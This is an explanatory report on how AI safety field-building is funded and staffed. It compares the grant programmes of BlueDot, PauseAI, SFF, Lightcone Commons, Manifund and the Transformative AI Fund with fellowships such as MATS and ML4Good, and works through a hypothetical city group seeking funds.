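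Kairos reported 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. At least 37 of those universities must have had only one fellow. Many groups will therefore lose their link with Pathfinder when one student graduates, unless a successor applies. Kairos took applications for another round until 23 November 2025, and the autumn 2026 round followed.

Pathfinder can only choose among students who have thought of running a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds and works with, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its organisers look for capable students who have not yet had the idea, persuade them to found a group and help them until they can join Pathfinder. Coefficient would have had little chance of finding these students itself, since they had not applied for anything.

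### Career grants move to BlueDot

BlueDot gradually took over Coefficient's programme of grants to individuals. From May 2026 the two organisations evaluated applications together, while Coefficient made the final decisions. On 4 September Coefficient handed the programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

BlueDot takes about two weeks to review proposals for its *Career Transition Grants*, whereas Coefficient Giving aimed to review those for its *Career development and transition funding* within six. BlueDot also gives grantees more support during the grant. Grantees send a short update every week and regularly discuss whether to keep, change or narrow their plan. They can also get introductions to people who might help.

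The handover also made the programme narrower. Coefficient paid for master's degrees and doctorates, which BlueDot generally won't fund because it thinks most people can find a more direct route into the field. One of Coefficient's grants helped Alexandra Souly leave a software job at Microsoft for a master's at University College London, and she later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Another supported Cecil Abungu's doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge while he worked with the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, which trains researchers on the continent. Both grants would probably have needed an exception under BlueDot's rules. Coefficient chose them as success stories, however, so they are weak evidence about the average grant.

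Robi Rahman used a Coefficient grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's in data science, and went on to work at the research organisation Epoch AI. Part-time study no longer qualifies either, because BlueDot requires people with a career-transition grant to work on the transition full time. If they find a full-time job before the money runs out, they have to return the rest.

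Nationality and residence also matter more than before. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 23 countries and territories to which it cannot send money, including China, India and Russia. Coefficient accepted applications from any country, though it may have faced some of the same legal limits on payments. Most of the other places on BlueDot's list are under sanctions or at war, but India has many engineers. An Indian applicant living in London may still qualify, but one in Bengaluru may not find an equivalent programme.

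### BlueDot's four kinds of grant

BlueDot now makes four kinds of grant. These were its sizes, decision times and running totals in November 2026:

| Grant | Purpose | Size | Decision | Awarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Projects, events, travel, research time | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | $4.3M in 1,359 grants |
| Career Transition | A full-time move into the field | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | $5.3M in 84 grants |
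| Media | Journalists, writers and creators | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | $803,000 in 11 grants |
| Seed | New projects and organisations | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | $1.5M in 19 grants |

The totals also include biosecurity. Rapid Grants average about $3,200 and make up 92% of the grants but only 36% of the money. Career Transition Grants average about $63,000. BlueDot seems to reclassify grants sometimes, since Manifund counted 95 Career Transition Grants on 1 November but BlueDot's total later that month was 84.

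BlueDot's Rapid Grants began as a way to pay for computing. When BlueDot decided to expand the programme, it had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly to its own course participants and facilitators. Typical recipients needed a few hundred dollars to test a model or repeat an experiment. But BlueDot thought some of its best grants had gone to other kinds of work, so it opened the programme to events and field-building and raised the limit to $10,000, which it has since doubled.

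The application takes about 15 minutes. After approval, the recipient submits a claim, and BlueDot makes any necessary checks and pays the whole sum at once. A short report is due within 60 days of the end of the project. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, applicants have a better chance if they have taken or taught a BlueDot course or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. This preference probably helps BlueDot decide in five days, because it already knows something about many applicants. It also disadvantages the first organiser in a new city, who may have no community to be active in. The courses are one way round this, as BlueDot does not require applicants to be well known elsewhere.

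BlueDot has few staff for this work. Manifund found 18 people on BlueDot's staff list at the start of November, two of them "Talent Investors" and none with "grants" in their title. BlueDot's chief executive planned to grow from about 20 people to around 50 over the following year. BlueDot had $71 million in funding by September, including $25.6 million over three years that Coefficient gave it in 2025. At its current size, a shortage of staff time could therefore limit its grants before a shortage of money does.

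### PauseAI's microgrants

PauseAI makes even smaller grants to its volunteers. These microgrants, typically under €2,000, each pay for a single project with a clear end, such as an event, a survey or a newspaper article. Applicants must already have joined through PauseAI's international website and signed its volunteer agreement. A local chapter also needs a signed memorandum of understanding. The organising director and the chief executive choose the projects, and PauseAI promises an answer within a month.

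PauseAI's grant process can take several times as long as BlueDot's does for a grant of up to $20,000. PauseAI mainly checks whether a project serves its campaign, and it reserves the right to give more to some regions than to others. The recipient usually gets the money in advance, after signing a letter that sets out the deliverables, and must submit a report with receipts within a month of finishing. Regular work for PauseAI doesn't qualify, but the organisation has a separate stipend programme for longer-term volunteers.

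### A city group looks for $8,000, then $80,000

A hypothetical group of working adults meets to discuss AI safety in a city where BlueDot can send money. The group needs $8,000 for a year of talks and weekend workshops. If those go well, it will need $80,000 to pay an organiser.

| Route | $8,000 for events | $80,000 for a salary | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | No, students only | No | About a week after the deadline |
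| BlueDot Rapid Grant | Yes | No, above the limit | About 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grant | No, too small a request | Perhaps, for one person's full-time move | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot Seed Grant | No, too small a request | Yes, if the group is new | About 4 weeks |
| PauseAI microgrant | About a quarter of it, for PauseAI projects | No | Up to a month |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Possibly | Possibly | First response within 21 days |
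| Coefficient capacity-building call | Possibly, but very small for Coefficient | Yes | Up to 3 months |
| Manifund | Yes, if a donor is interested | Yes, if a donor is interested | Days, or never |

The organisers can raise the $8,000 fairly easily. A Rapid Grant from BlueDot can cover venues and meetups, and they could have an answer within a week. Their application should include the budget with specific costs that BlueDot asks for, and mention anyone in the group who has taken its courses. If BlueDot refuses, they can post a public proposal on Manifund or write a one- to three-page application to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 for individuals and young organisations anywhere. They won't get the mentor that Pathfinder would give to students running the same events, so they may have to ask a network such as ENAIS for advice.

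The group's organisers have to decide whether to request the $80,000 for a person or an organisation. If one of them wants to leave a job and run the group, a Career Transition Grant might fit. BlueDot accepts plans to establish a lasting independent contribution, but it directs people who mainly want to fund a new organisation to its Seed Grants. It also insists that the Career Transition Grant is a fellowship, not a salary, so the group would not become an employer, and the organiser would have to work out the tax and manage without the protections of an employment contract.

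A Seed Grant suits a new group better. It can support the first 6 to 12 months, and BlueDot can introduce the group to larger funders afterwards. An older group has a harder time finding a grant, especially if it wants a half-time organiser, because it is no longer new, the organiser isn't making a full-time career move, and the salary is above the limit for a Rapid Grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) takes applications from city and national groups, but its remit is effective altruism and it recommends that eligible groups try CEA's Community Building Grants first. The Transformative AI Fund makes grants of this size and says it responds in six to eight weeks, though it warned in autumn 2026 that replies were taking longer.

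Coefficient is the remaining option. Its open call for capacity-building work explicitly covers groups and does not require them to be new or made up of students. But the group's $80,000 request would be less than a twentieth of Coefficient's average listed grant in 2025, and Coefficient has been moving small grants of this kind to other organisations. None of those organisations has taken over long-term salaries for non-student groups.

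The group also has to apply early for its next grant. If a Seed Grant lasts six months and Coefficient takes three months to decide, the organiser must apply by the end of the third month. By then a new group may have held only two or three events with a paid organiser, which is not much evidence to support a request for another year's salary.

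## How pooled funds choose what to support

A city group whose Seed Grant is about to run out can also apply to a pooled fund. The fund's donors must decide whose judgement to follow when evaluators disagree, and who pays when several donors like the same group.

### The S-process step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly supports work on extinction risk from AI, has the most elaborate method. It's called the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation, because an app shows where the money would go while people are still discussing the applications. A round works roughly like this:

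1. The funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.
2. The evaluators read the applications and enter a curve for each project they assess. The curve sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The evaluators discuss their differences in a series of meetings. They vote on which topics to discuss first, and can change their curves until the last meeting ends.
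4. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, which show how much they value letting each one direct another dollar.
5. The app hands out the money in small slices. A funder's next slice goes to the evaluator whom that funder currently values most, and from there to the project which that evaluator currently values most. The values then fall slightly, and the app repeats the step until the money runs out.
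6. The funders look at the resulting grants and decide whether to make them. In its 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also let them adjust the amounts at this stage.

Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 to divide between a translation project and a workshop. She values the first dollar to the translation project at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. She values the workshop's first dollar at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. The app gives the first $80,000 to the translation project, whose next dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as the workshop's first. It splits the rest so that the next dollar to either project is always worth the same. The translation project ends up with $100,000 and the workshop with $50,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5 points. Only the ratio between her scores matters, so evaluators don't have to agree on what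 a point means.

Evaluators don't vote on grants, so one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded if a funder trusts that person enough. This helps unusual projects that a committee might reject. Other evaluators can stop the grant only by changing the supporter's mind or the funder's. The results can look odd from outside because, if other people's money has already paid for an evaluator's favourite projects, the app spends hers on projects further down her list.

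### How Lightcone Commons splits the cost

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop the original S-process, launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of it to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Instead of curves, each evaluator submits a priority order showing how they would spend money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might support one project until a second looks equally good, then support both until a third looks as good. Funders can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators to follow, or do both.

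When several funders want to pay for the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, if Ana is giving $10 million and Ben is giving $5 million, and both want to support a $300,000 training course, Ana pays $200,000 and Ben pays $100,000.

The same rule applies when Ana and Ben follow evaluators. Suppose both want an evaluator called Dana to direct $3 million, so Ana provides $2 million and Ben $1 million. Ana then gives her other $8 million to Chidi to direct, and Ben gives his other $4 million to Emil. The three evaluators split costs in proportion to the amounts they direct. Three of the projects in the round might turn out as follows.

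| Project | Who wants it | Paid from each evaluator's budget | Ana pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | Dana, up to $300,000 | Dana $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Conference | All three, up to $150,000 | Chidi $80,000, Dana $30,000, Emil $40,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Translation project | Chidi up to $150,000, Emil up to $240,000 | Chidi $100,000, Emil $140,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |

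Ben has half as much money as Ana but pays more for the translation project, because only Emil wanted to fund its last $90,000.

The proportional rule is meant to stop donors waiting for each other. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts donors with investors, who want to get into a good company first. A donor does better by going last, since others may already have paid for the popular projects. Under the rule, Ben gains nothing by waiting, but he could still pretend not to want the training course. If Ana wanted it anyway, she would pay the full $300,000 and Ben would have $100,000 more to spend elsewhere.

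Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator in four SFF rounds, thinks this sort of gaming is possible but hard to hide. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he writes that people can play honestly and expect things to go well. Funders and evaluators can normally see the evaluators' priority orders. If one funder changes a budget or ranking at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently excludes any who don't.

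Nobody can veto another funder's grant, so a project that most evaluators consider harmful can still get money from the one funder who likes it. Habryka expects participants to disagree strongly about some projects and still share the cost of others. Without such a platform, Mowshowitz expects much of the new money from AI companies to go to safe, well-known organisations or to sit unspent.

### Less reading and more frequent rounds

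SFF's 2026 evaluators had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, which left at most about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he had in earlier rounds, and still felt short of time although he already knew many of the applicants. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Scoring was also hard because evaluators had to reduce many conflicting considerations to the value of one more dollar of funding.

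Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise and doesn't require them to attend meetings. Its staff read each application on arrival, rate it from one to five stars and tag it by subject. Evaluators also see a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation, then 20 to 30 hours for each round.

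He estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about ten to choose among the evaluators on the platform, and about fifty to choose projects directly. A new donor would therefore save around forty hours by following an evaluator's judgement. Funders can read or watch debates between evaluators, which are meant to help them decide whom to follow.

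Funders normally pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they follow. In the example above, Ana's $200,000 for the training course would cost her $210,000. The fee rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not their grants turn out well. It would reward good judgement only if funders stopped following evaluators with poor results, and many results will take years to appear.

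At its launch, Lightcone Commons planned a round every three months, and it now aims for one every month. Habryka hopes this will cut the average wait to two or three weeks in early 2027. SFF closed its 2026 main round to applications on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later, which is too long a wait for an organiser with three months of salary left.

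### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round

In that round SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, after revising its first published total down slightly. It had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million. The average grant was about $549,000, well above what most local groups need. In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants.

Much of the growth came from Dustin Moskovitz's $29.03 million, since Jaan Tallinn had been the only funder in 2025. But Tallinn's $34.10 million also exceeded the top of the estimate.

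The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its evaluators into three tracks. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigned six to a general track, for which SFF expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million, and set up smaller tracks focused on fairness and freedom. According to Manifund, the freedom track ended up with $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The general track received $13.49 million and the fairness track $8.02 million. SFF attributed the other $10.40 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the evaluators' opinions.

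All three tracks considered every application that was guaranteed a place in the round. The freedom track's large total therefore probably reflects how far the funders chose to follow its evaluators more than a surge of applications about freedom. Applicants could not have predicted this from the estimates. The round also drew complaints about delays and about recommended grants that did not go ahead.

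### Faster grants between rounds

SFF's speculation grants support projects that can't wait for a funding round. Around 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants outside the main process. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Their budgets can grow through a system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) calls "impact futures".

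Speculators also help decide who enters the main round. An applicant who receives a speculation grant is guaranteed consideration, and more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add applications without a grant, but in practice most applicants must first convince one of about 40 speculators.

Lightcone Commons has dropped this requirement but kept a way to pay people quickly. A funder can give a budget to a "direct grantor", who makes grants alone. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder makes up some of the loss. Grantors can therefore fund a promising group between rounds, but they use up their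 budgets if evaluators rarely agree with them.

### The first Lightcone Commons round

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report about the round on its website. It had planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November it expected about $45 million. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, said that the funders had collectively decided to give it $275,000.

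At $45 million, the evaluators' 2% would be at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 across the fifteen evaluators confirmed by November. Each evaluator's share depends on how many funders follow them. Lightcone Commons describes this pay as somewhat below industry levels but better than almost anything else in the nonprofit sector.

The round brought in several new donors but still relied on familiar ones. In July's tentative list of funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of roughly $24 million. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on others giving the same amount. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI companies. If so, a crash in those companies' value could reduce the budgets of SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving at the same time. Pooling doesn't protect applicants from such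 a crash unless some donors made their money elsewhere.

### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion. In 2025, 13 of these regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. For 2026, Manifund proposed to start 10 to 15 people with $100,000 each. If it could raise $5 million, it wanted to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

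Manifund argues that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone who knows one research area well may notice a few opportunities that a busy foundation would miss. In 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was hesitating to ask an AI lab for a desk and access to its models. Becker gave him $7,200 for five weeks of research, so that Long could put off applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first welfare evaluations officially commissioned by an AI company.

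Manifund's largest claimed success is Timaeus, a research organisation that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund treats the early grant like an investment in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

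The calculation measures how well an organisation raised money, which is only loosely related to how much its research reduced risk. Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example after it had succeeded. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so an outsider could check how many of the others produced results, but its fundraising appeal focuses on the best ones.

Regrantors can act quickly because they don't need anyone else's approval, but this also means there may be nobody to catch a bad grant. Nathan Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, worries that the field is returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave individuals regranting budgets. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, asked which grants from that period did the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better.

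### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time, and a small team of managers chose which applications to fund from a shared budget. From 2017 to its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. That is about $43,000 per grant, less than a tenth of SFF's average in 2026. Many individuals and organisations received their first grant from the LTFF.

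The fund's managers mostly worked on it part-time, alongside research, policy work or running organisations. They knew the field but had little time for a steady flow of small applications. The fund gave away around $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million in total.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave other reasons for closing it besides the work and risk that unusual grants created for CEA. He had begun to shape his choices around what CEA could easily handle. He and the other managers also saw better uses for their time, and more funders had entered the field. The managers didn't want to pass the fund's name to a new team because they thought its reputation reflected the judgement of particular people.

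The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Several managers still make grants part time, as evaluators for Lightcone Commons or through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

The Transformative AI Fund keeps the LTFF's open application and small, speculative grants. Its grants are usually under $150,000, and it expects them to exceed $300,000 only rarely. Unlike the LTFF, it has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It also has a narrower remit, supporting work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. It has promised quarterly reports on its grants and response times, with the first due before the end of 2026.

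EA Funds argues that open applications find projects that no funder would have thought to request. It accepts that most of its grants will achieve little and hopes that a few will make up for the rest. Coefficient's staff, by contrast, increasingly decide which organisations should exist and then look for founders. Coefficient closed one open call to make time for this.

In 2026, Manifund ran the grantmaking.ai round, a call open to all, with $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi. The round received 581 applications and funded 33 of them, or about 6%, with an average grant of $30,303.

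| Method | Who chooses | Time to a decision | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | Funders, guided by twelve evaluators in 2026 | About five months after the deadline in 2026 | $63.13M in 115 grants |
| SFF speculation grant | One of about 40 Speculators | Faster than a main round | About $20M in combined budgets |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, directly or through evaluators | About two months after the deadline in round one | About $45M expected in round one |
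| Manifund regranting | An individual regrantor | As little as a few days | $2M from 13 regrantors in 2025 |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time team | Six to eight weeks, but longer in autumn 2026 | About $1M to start with |

For the city group that needs $80,000, the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons look like the best of these options. SFF's main round is slow, and its grants are usually much larger. A regrantor would have to hear about the group first. The group can apply to more than one funder. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, so a public proposal on Manifund may reach its evaluators with little extra work.

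### Whether evaluators' time is the main limit

When Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers in spring 2026, it argued that donors had far more money than qualified people to spend it. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer, Coefficient expected that money to go unspent for another year. It often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

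An occasional SFF evaluator named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF's temporary evaluators found such organisations in a month or two, without years of grantmaking experience. He argued that if they did this well, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if the work was too hard for them, SFF might be doing harm and ought to stop.

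The Coefficient grantmaker who wrote the appeal gave several reasons why an organisation it liked might still need money. The organisation might be trying to rely less on Coefficient, or its next project might fall below Coefficient's standard. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review it. Only the last two reasons are mainly due to a shortage of staff time. He expected new staff on his own team to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which take much longer than responding to applications.

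If twelve evaluators each worked 30 hours on SFF's 2026 main round, they would have spent 360 hours in total, or about one hour for every $175,000. Even at three times those hours, the figure would be about $58,000 per hour. Mowshowitz, who complained repeatedly about the lack of time, also said he would gladly have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round had available.

Small grants follow a similar pattern. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91 applications, at least 58 of which received no funding. ACX Grants, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects in many fields, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that some of the rejected ideas were good, and attributes their rejection to a lack of money in some cases and a lack of time to evaluate them properly in others.

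Parikh doubts that more evaluator hours would be enough, even with billions of dollars to allocate. He thinks the field most needs to get better at noticing important, underrated ideas, and doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop that skill. According to EA Funds, the main shortage is of organisations able to use the money and founders to start them.

Coefficient's claim is convincing for the work it most wants to do, because designing an organisation and recruiting its founder takes many hours of skilled work that its staff have no quick way to replace. The claim is much less convincing as a description of all good grants. Established organisations could take more money after a fairly short review, and many small applicants have already passed a review and lack only a funder.

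### Whether evaluators favour people they know

Several features of these funds favour applicants whom evaluators already know. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore unfamiliar subjects and recommend organisations that never applied. Habryka personally chooses its evaluators, except those whom funders bring. Many of the evaluators work in the field they assess, including Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SFF's Speculators decide which applicants are guaranteed a place in the main round, and Manifund presents its regrantors' personal contacts as a strength.

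The grantmakers can also come from a narrow group. When Coefficient's appeal drew complaints that it wanted only experienced people, the same grantmaker named four colleagues whom his team had hired during or soon after their studies. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people at one funder are a small sample, but grantmakers who rely on their own contacts will tend to hear about people with similar backgrounds.

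Evaluators can favour applicants they know even without wanting to help friends. An evaluator with nine minutes for an application can judge a familiar organisation by its past work but has to take a stranger's claims largely on trust. Astral Codex Ten turned down some applicants because it couldn't examine their ideas closely enough to feel comfortable supporting them. Rejecting applications that are hard to check can be sensible for each grant, but it can also put new organisers in distant cities at a disadvantage every time they apply.

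Familiarity may also help evaluators make better choices. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant knows whether they finish projects, which an application form can't reliably show. If applicants the evaluators know succeed more often only because they have stronger records, that isn't evidence of bias.

Strangers can apply to the large open rounds, but none of these funds has published how often they succeed compared with applicants of similar quality whom the evaluators know. The funds could easily collect this data by asking evaluators to record, before scoring each application, whether they know the applicant. Evaluators probably favour people they know, given how they find and assess projects, but nobody has measured how much of this is unfair.

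### Whether regranting reaches more countries

A regrantor in Nairobi or Jakarta could meet organisers whom a grantmaker in San Francisco would never hear about. Manifund says that every grantmaker's networks and location limit what they can see. But it gives no figures for where its regrantors or their grantees live, so the effect of regranting on geographic reach is unknown.

Manifund's choice of regrantors may limit how widely its grants spread across regions. Manifund says that many of the best regrantors have been employees of AI labs, who mostly live in a handful of cities. It hopes that some will now add their own money to their budgets, which would favour rich places further. But donors can suggest their own regrantors, so someone who wanted to support groups in East Africa could nominate an organiser there. The pooled fund with the clearest regional aims, the Astralis Foundation,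 doesn't accept unsolicited applications.

Local knowledge also helps little if a fund can't send money to the country. Lightcone Commons accepts applicants from any country, but its *Apply for funding* warns that payments to India and Russia are close to impossible. A regrantor in Bengaluru might know which group to support but still need another way to pay it.

An independent researcher in India suggested to Habryka that a funder could commission research under a contract instead of making a grant. Indian law restricts foreign charitable contributions but, on the researcher's reading, exempts payment for services provided in the ordinary course of business. Habryka replied that most of his experience was with grants and that paying for services might be much easier. He promised to look into it and consider loosening the fund's restriction. Such a contract might suit a researcher with paying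 clients abroad, but not a volunteer group that needs money for a room and has no service to sell.

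## Training people and placing them across borders

People in Bengaluru can take a free online course even when rules keep a grant from reaching them. The difficulties start when the next step needs a visa, a flight or three months away from a job. A software developer in Johannesburg who wants to work on AI safety full time would probably begin with a course, go on to a bootcamp or a remote research project, then apply for a residential fellowship and look for a job from there.

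### Online courses and travelling bootcamps

BlueDot Impact's free online courses take 25 to 40 hours each, either in one intensive week or part time over several weeks. It had trained over 7,000 people by April 2026 and counted more than 10,000 alumni by November. The developer needs no visa to take one and can keep her job. A local group that teaches through AI Safety Collab could offer her something similar.

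A bootcamp is a bigger commitment for her. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people, some on technical work and some on governance and strategy. Accommodation and meals are included. Participants pay for their own travel, though ML4Good helps some people from the region who need it. Its application form asks people to choose a bootcamp in their own part of the world, partly to reduce travel and partly so that they meet others who live nearby. *Spring '26 bootcamps*, a listing on an EA opportunities board, included France, Germany, Canada and South Africa among the locations, so the developer could have attended one without leaving the country.

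Carolina Oliveira, who has since left ML4Good, gave Gáspár the organisation's usual figures in an interview. A round drew 130 to 150 applications. About 40 applicants got a 15-minute interview and 20 got a place, or roughly one in seven. ML4Good added the interviews because language models had made written applications harder to judge. The average bootcamp cost €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, and the cheapest cost €22,000. ML4Good capped travel support at €180 per person, which would cover a train across France but probably not a flight from Nairobi to Johannesburg.

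### Remote research projects

If the developer can't take eight days off, she can try research from home through SPAR, Kairos's mentorship programme. SPAR pairs mentees with experienced researchers for three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week, and offered over 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentees work unpaid for experience and a result to show employers.

SPAR's acceptance rate has roughly halved, to between 8% and 10%, although the programme has grown. DailyRemote's *SPAR Research Manager*, a copy of a Kairos job advert, reports over 2,000 applicants and over 400 mentees in a typical round. For its latest round, Kairos received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weaker, but the number of good ones has risen too.

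Applicants can improve their odds of finding a mentor. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 found one, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. Some of that gap may come from keener applicants sending more applications. But the most popular project that round had 249 applicants and the least popular had five, so someone with no contacts in the field can gain a lot by applying to less famous mentors.

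### Residential fellowships and shared offices

The best-known fellowship is MATS, which ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London in autumn 2026. It paid fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and gave each $8,000 a month for computing. It accepts only exceptional fellows remotely, case by case.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and around 120 received offers, or between 5% and 6%. An analysis of that round by MATS explains the selection:

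1. Applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model filtered out those who clearly fell short.
2. A language model scored the rest. On the main technical track, research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. About 600 people went through.
3. Those people applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

The second stage multiplied an applicant's research-skills score by 0.6 if their experience was far from the research they wanted to do. Someone with otherwise perfect marks would lose a fifth of their total score. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, but this penalty lowers the scores of some of them.

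Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London that has about 25 places and accepts around 3% of applicants. Fellows receive £6,000 to £8,000, meals and help with travel and accommodation, according to Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. GovAI, which studies AI governance, took a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025 and for the first time had groups in both London and Washington. Anthropic lists the stipend for its four-month fellowship in pounds and Canadian dollars as well as US dollars. The fellowship pays $3,850 a week, about three times as much as MATS.

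| Programme | Place and length | What participants receive | Recent intake | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | Online, 25 to 40 hours | Free teaching | Over 10,000 alumni in total | 28% or 47%, depending on the course (March 2025) |
| ML4Good | Several regions, 8 days | Teaching, room, meals | About 20 per bootcamp | About 14% |
| SPAR | Remote, 3 months part time | A mentor | Over 500 | 8% to 10% |
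| MATS | Berkeley or London, 10 to 12 weeks | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel | About 120 | 5% to 6% |
| Pivotal | London, 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000, meals, help with travel and housing | About 25 | About 3% |

Fellows often work in a shared office beside people from other organisations. Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI. In Berkeley, Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* offers a desk, housing, travel and weekday meals to people who already work full time on AI safety. *Visiting Fellow*, an opportunity-board listing for the same programme, describes a stay of three to six months in a building with over 100 researchers and staff.

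Fellowship programmes do most of their selection at admission, before anyone has seen the applicants work, and most fellows who apply for an extension get one. MATS accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for a further 6 to 12 months of funding in recent rounds, and Pivotal accepted about 90% of those who wanted up to six months more.

### How people find the next place

Much of the matching still depends on personal referrals. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts, and ML4Good asks its readers for referrals. Job boards are better at reaching people outside these networks, but they don't help employers choose among hundreds of applications.

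Several organisations have therefore built directories. High Impact Professionals, an EA career organisation, had over 4,500 people and 290 organisations in its directory in 2025. It also reported more than 50 career changes that year, but most came through its training programme, so the directory's size is weak evidence of how many people it places. 80,000 Hours proposes candidates to employers itself. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) points to 15 of its placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

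Kairos is testing a shared database called Talent Commons with field-building organisations in the United States. It would hold information about people who have applied to or completed programmes and who agree to be included. They could see their whole profile and leave at any time. Kairos wants the database to become the usual place to look for candidates, and perhaps the basis for a single application to several research programmes. A common application would save applicants a lot of work. But employers might come to search only the database, which would hurt anyone who has never applied to a participating programme.

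A simpler improvement would be a better rejection letter. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests telling strong applicants they met the standard, listing similar programmes that are open, and letting applicants who narrowly missed a place skip the first stage elsewhere. Two fellowships that look alike may select quite different people, so a rejection from one isn't much evidence about an applicant's chances at the other.

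### Where the chain breaks

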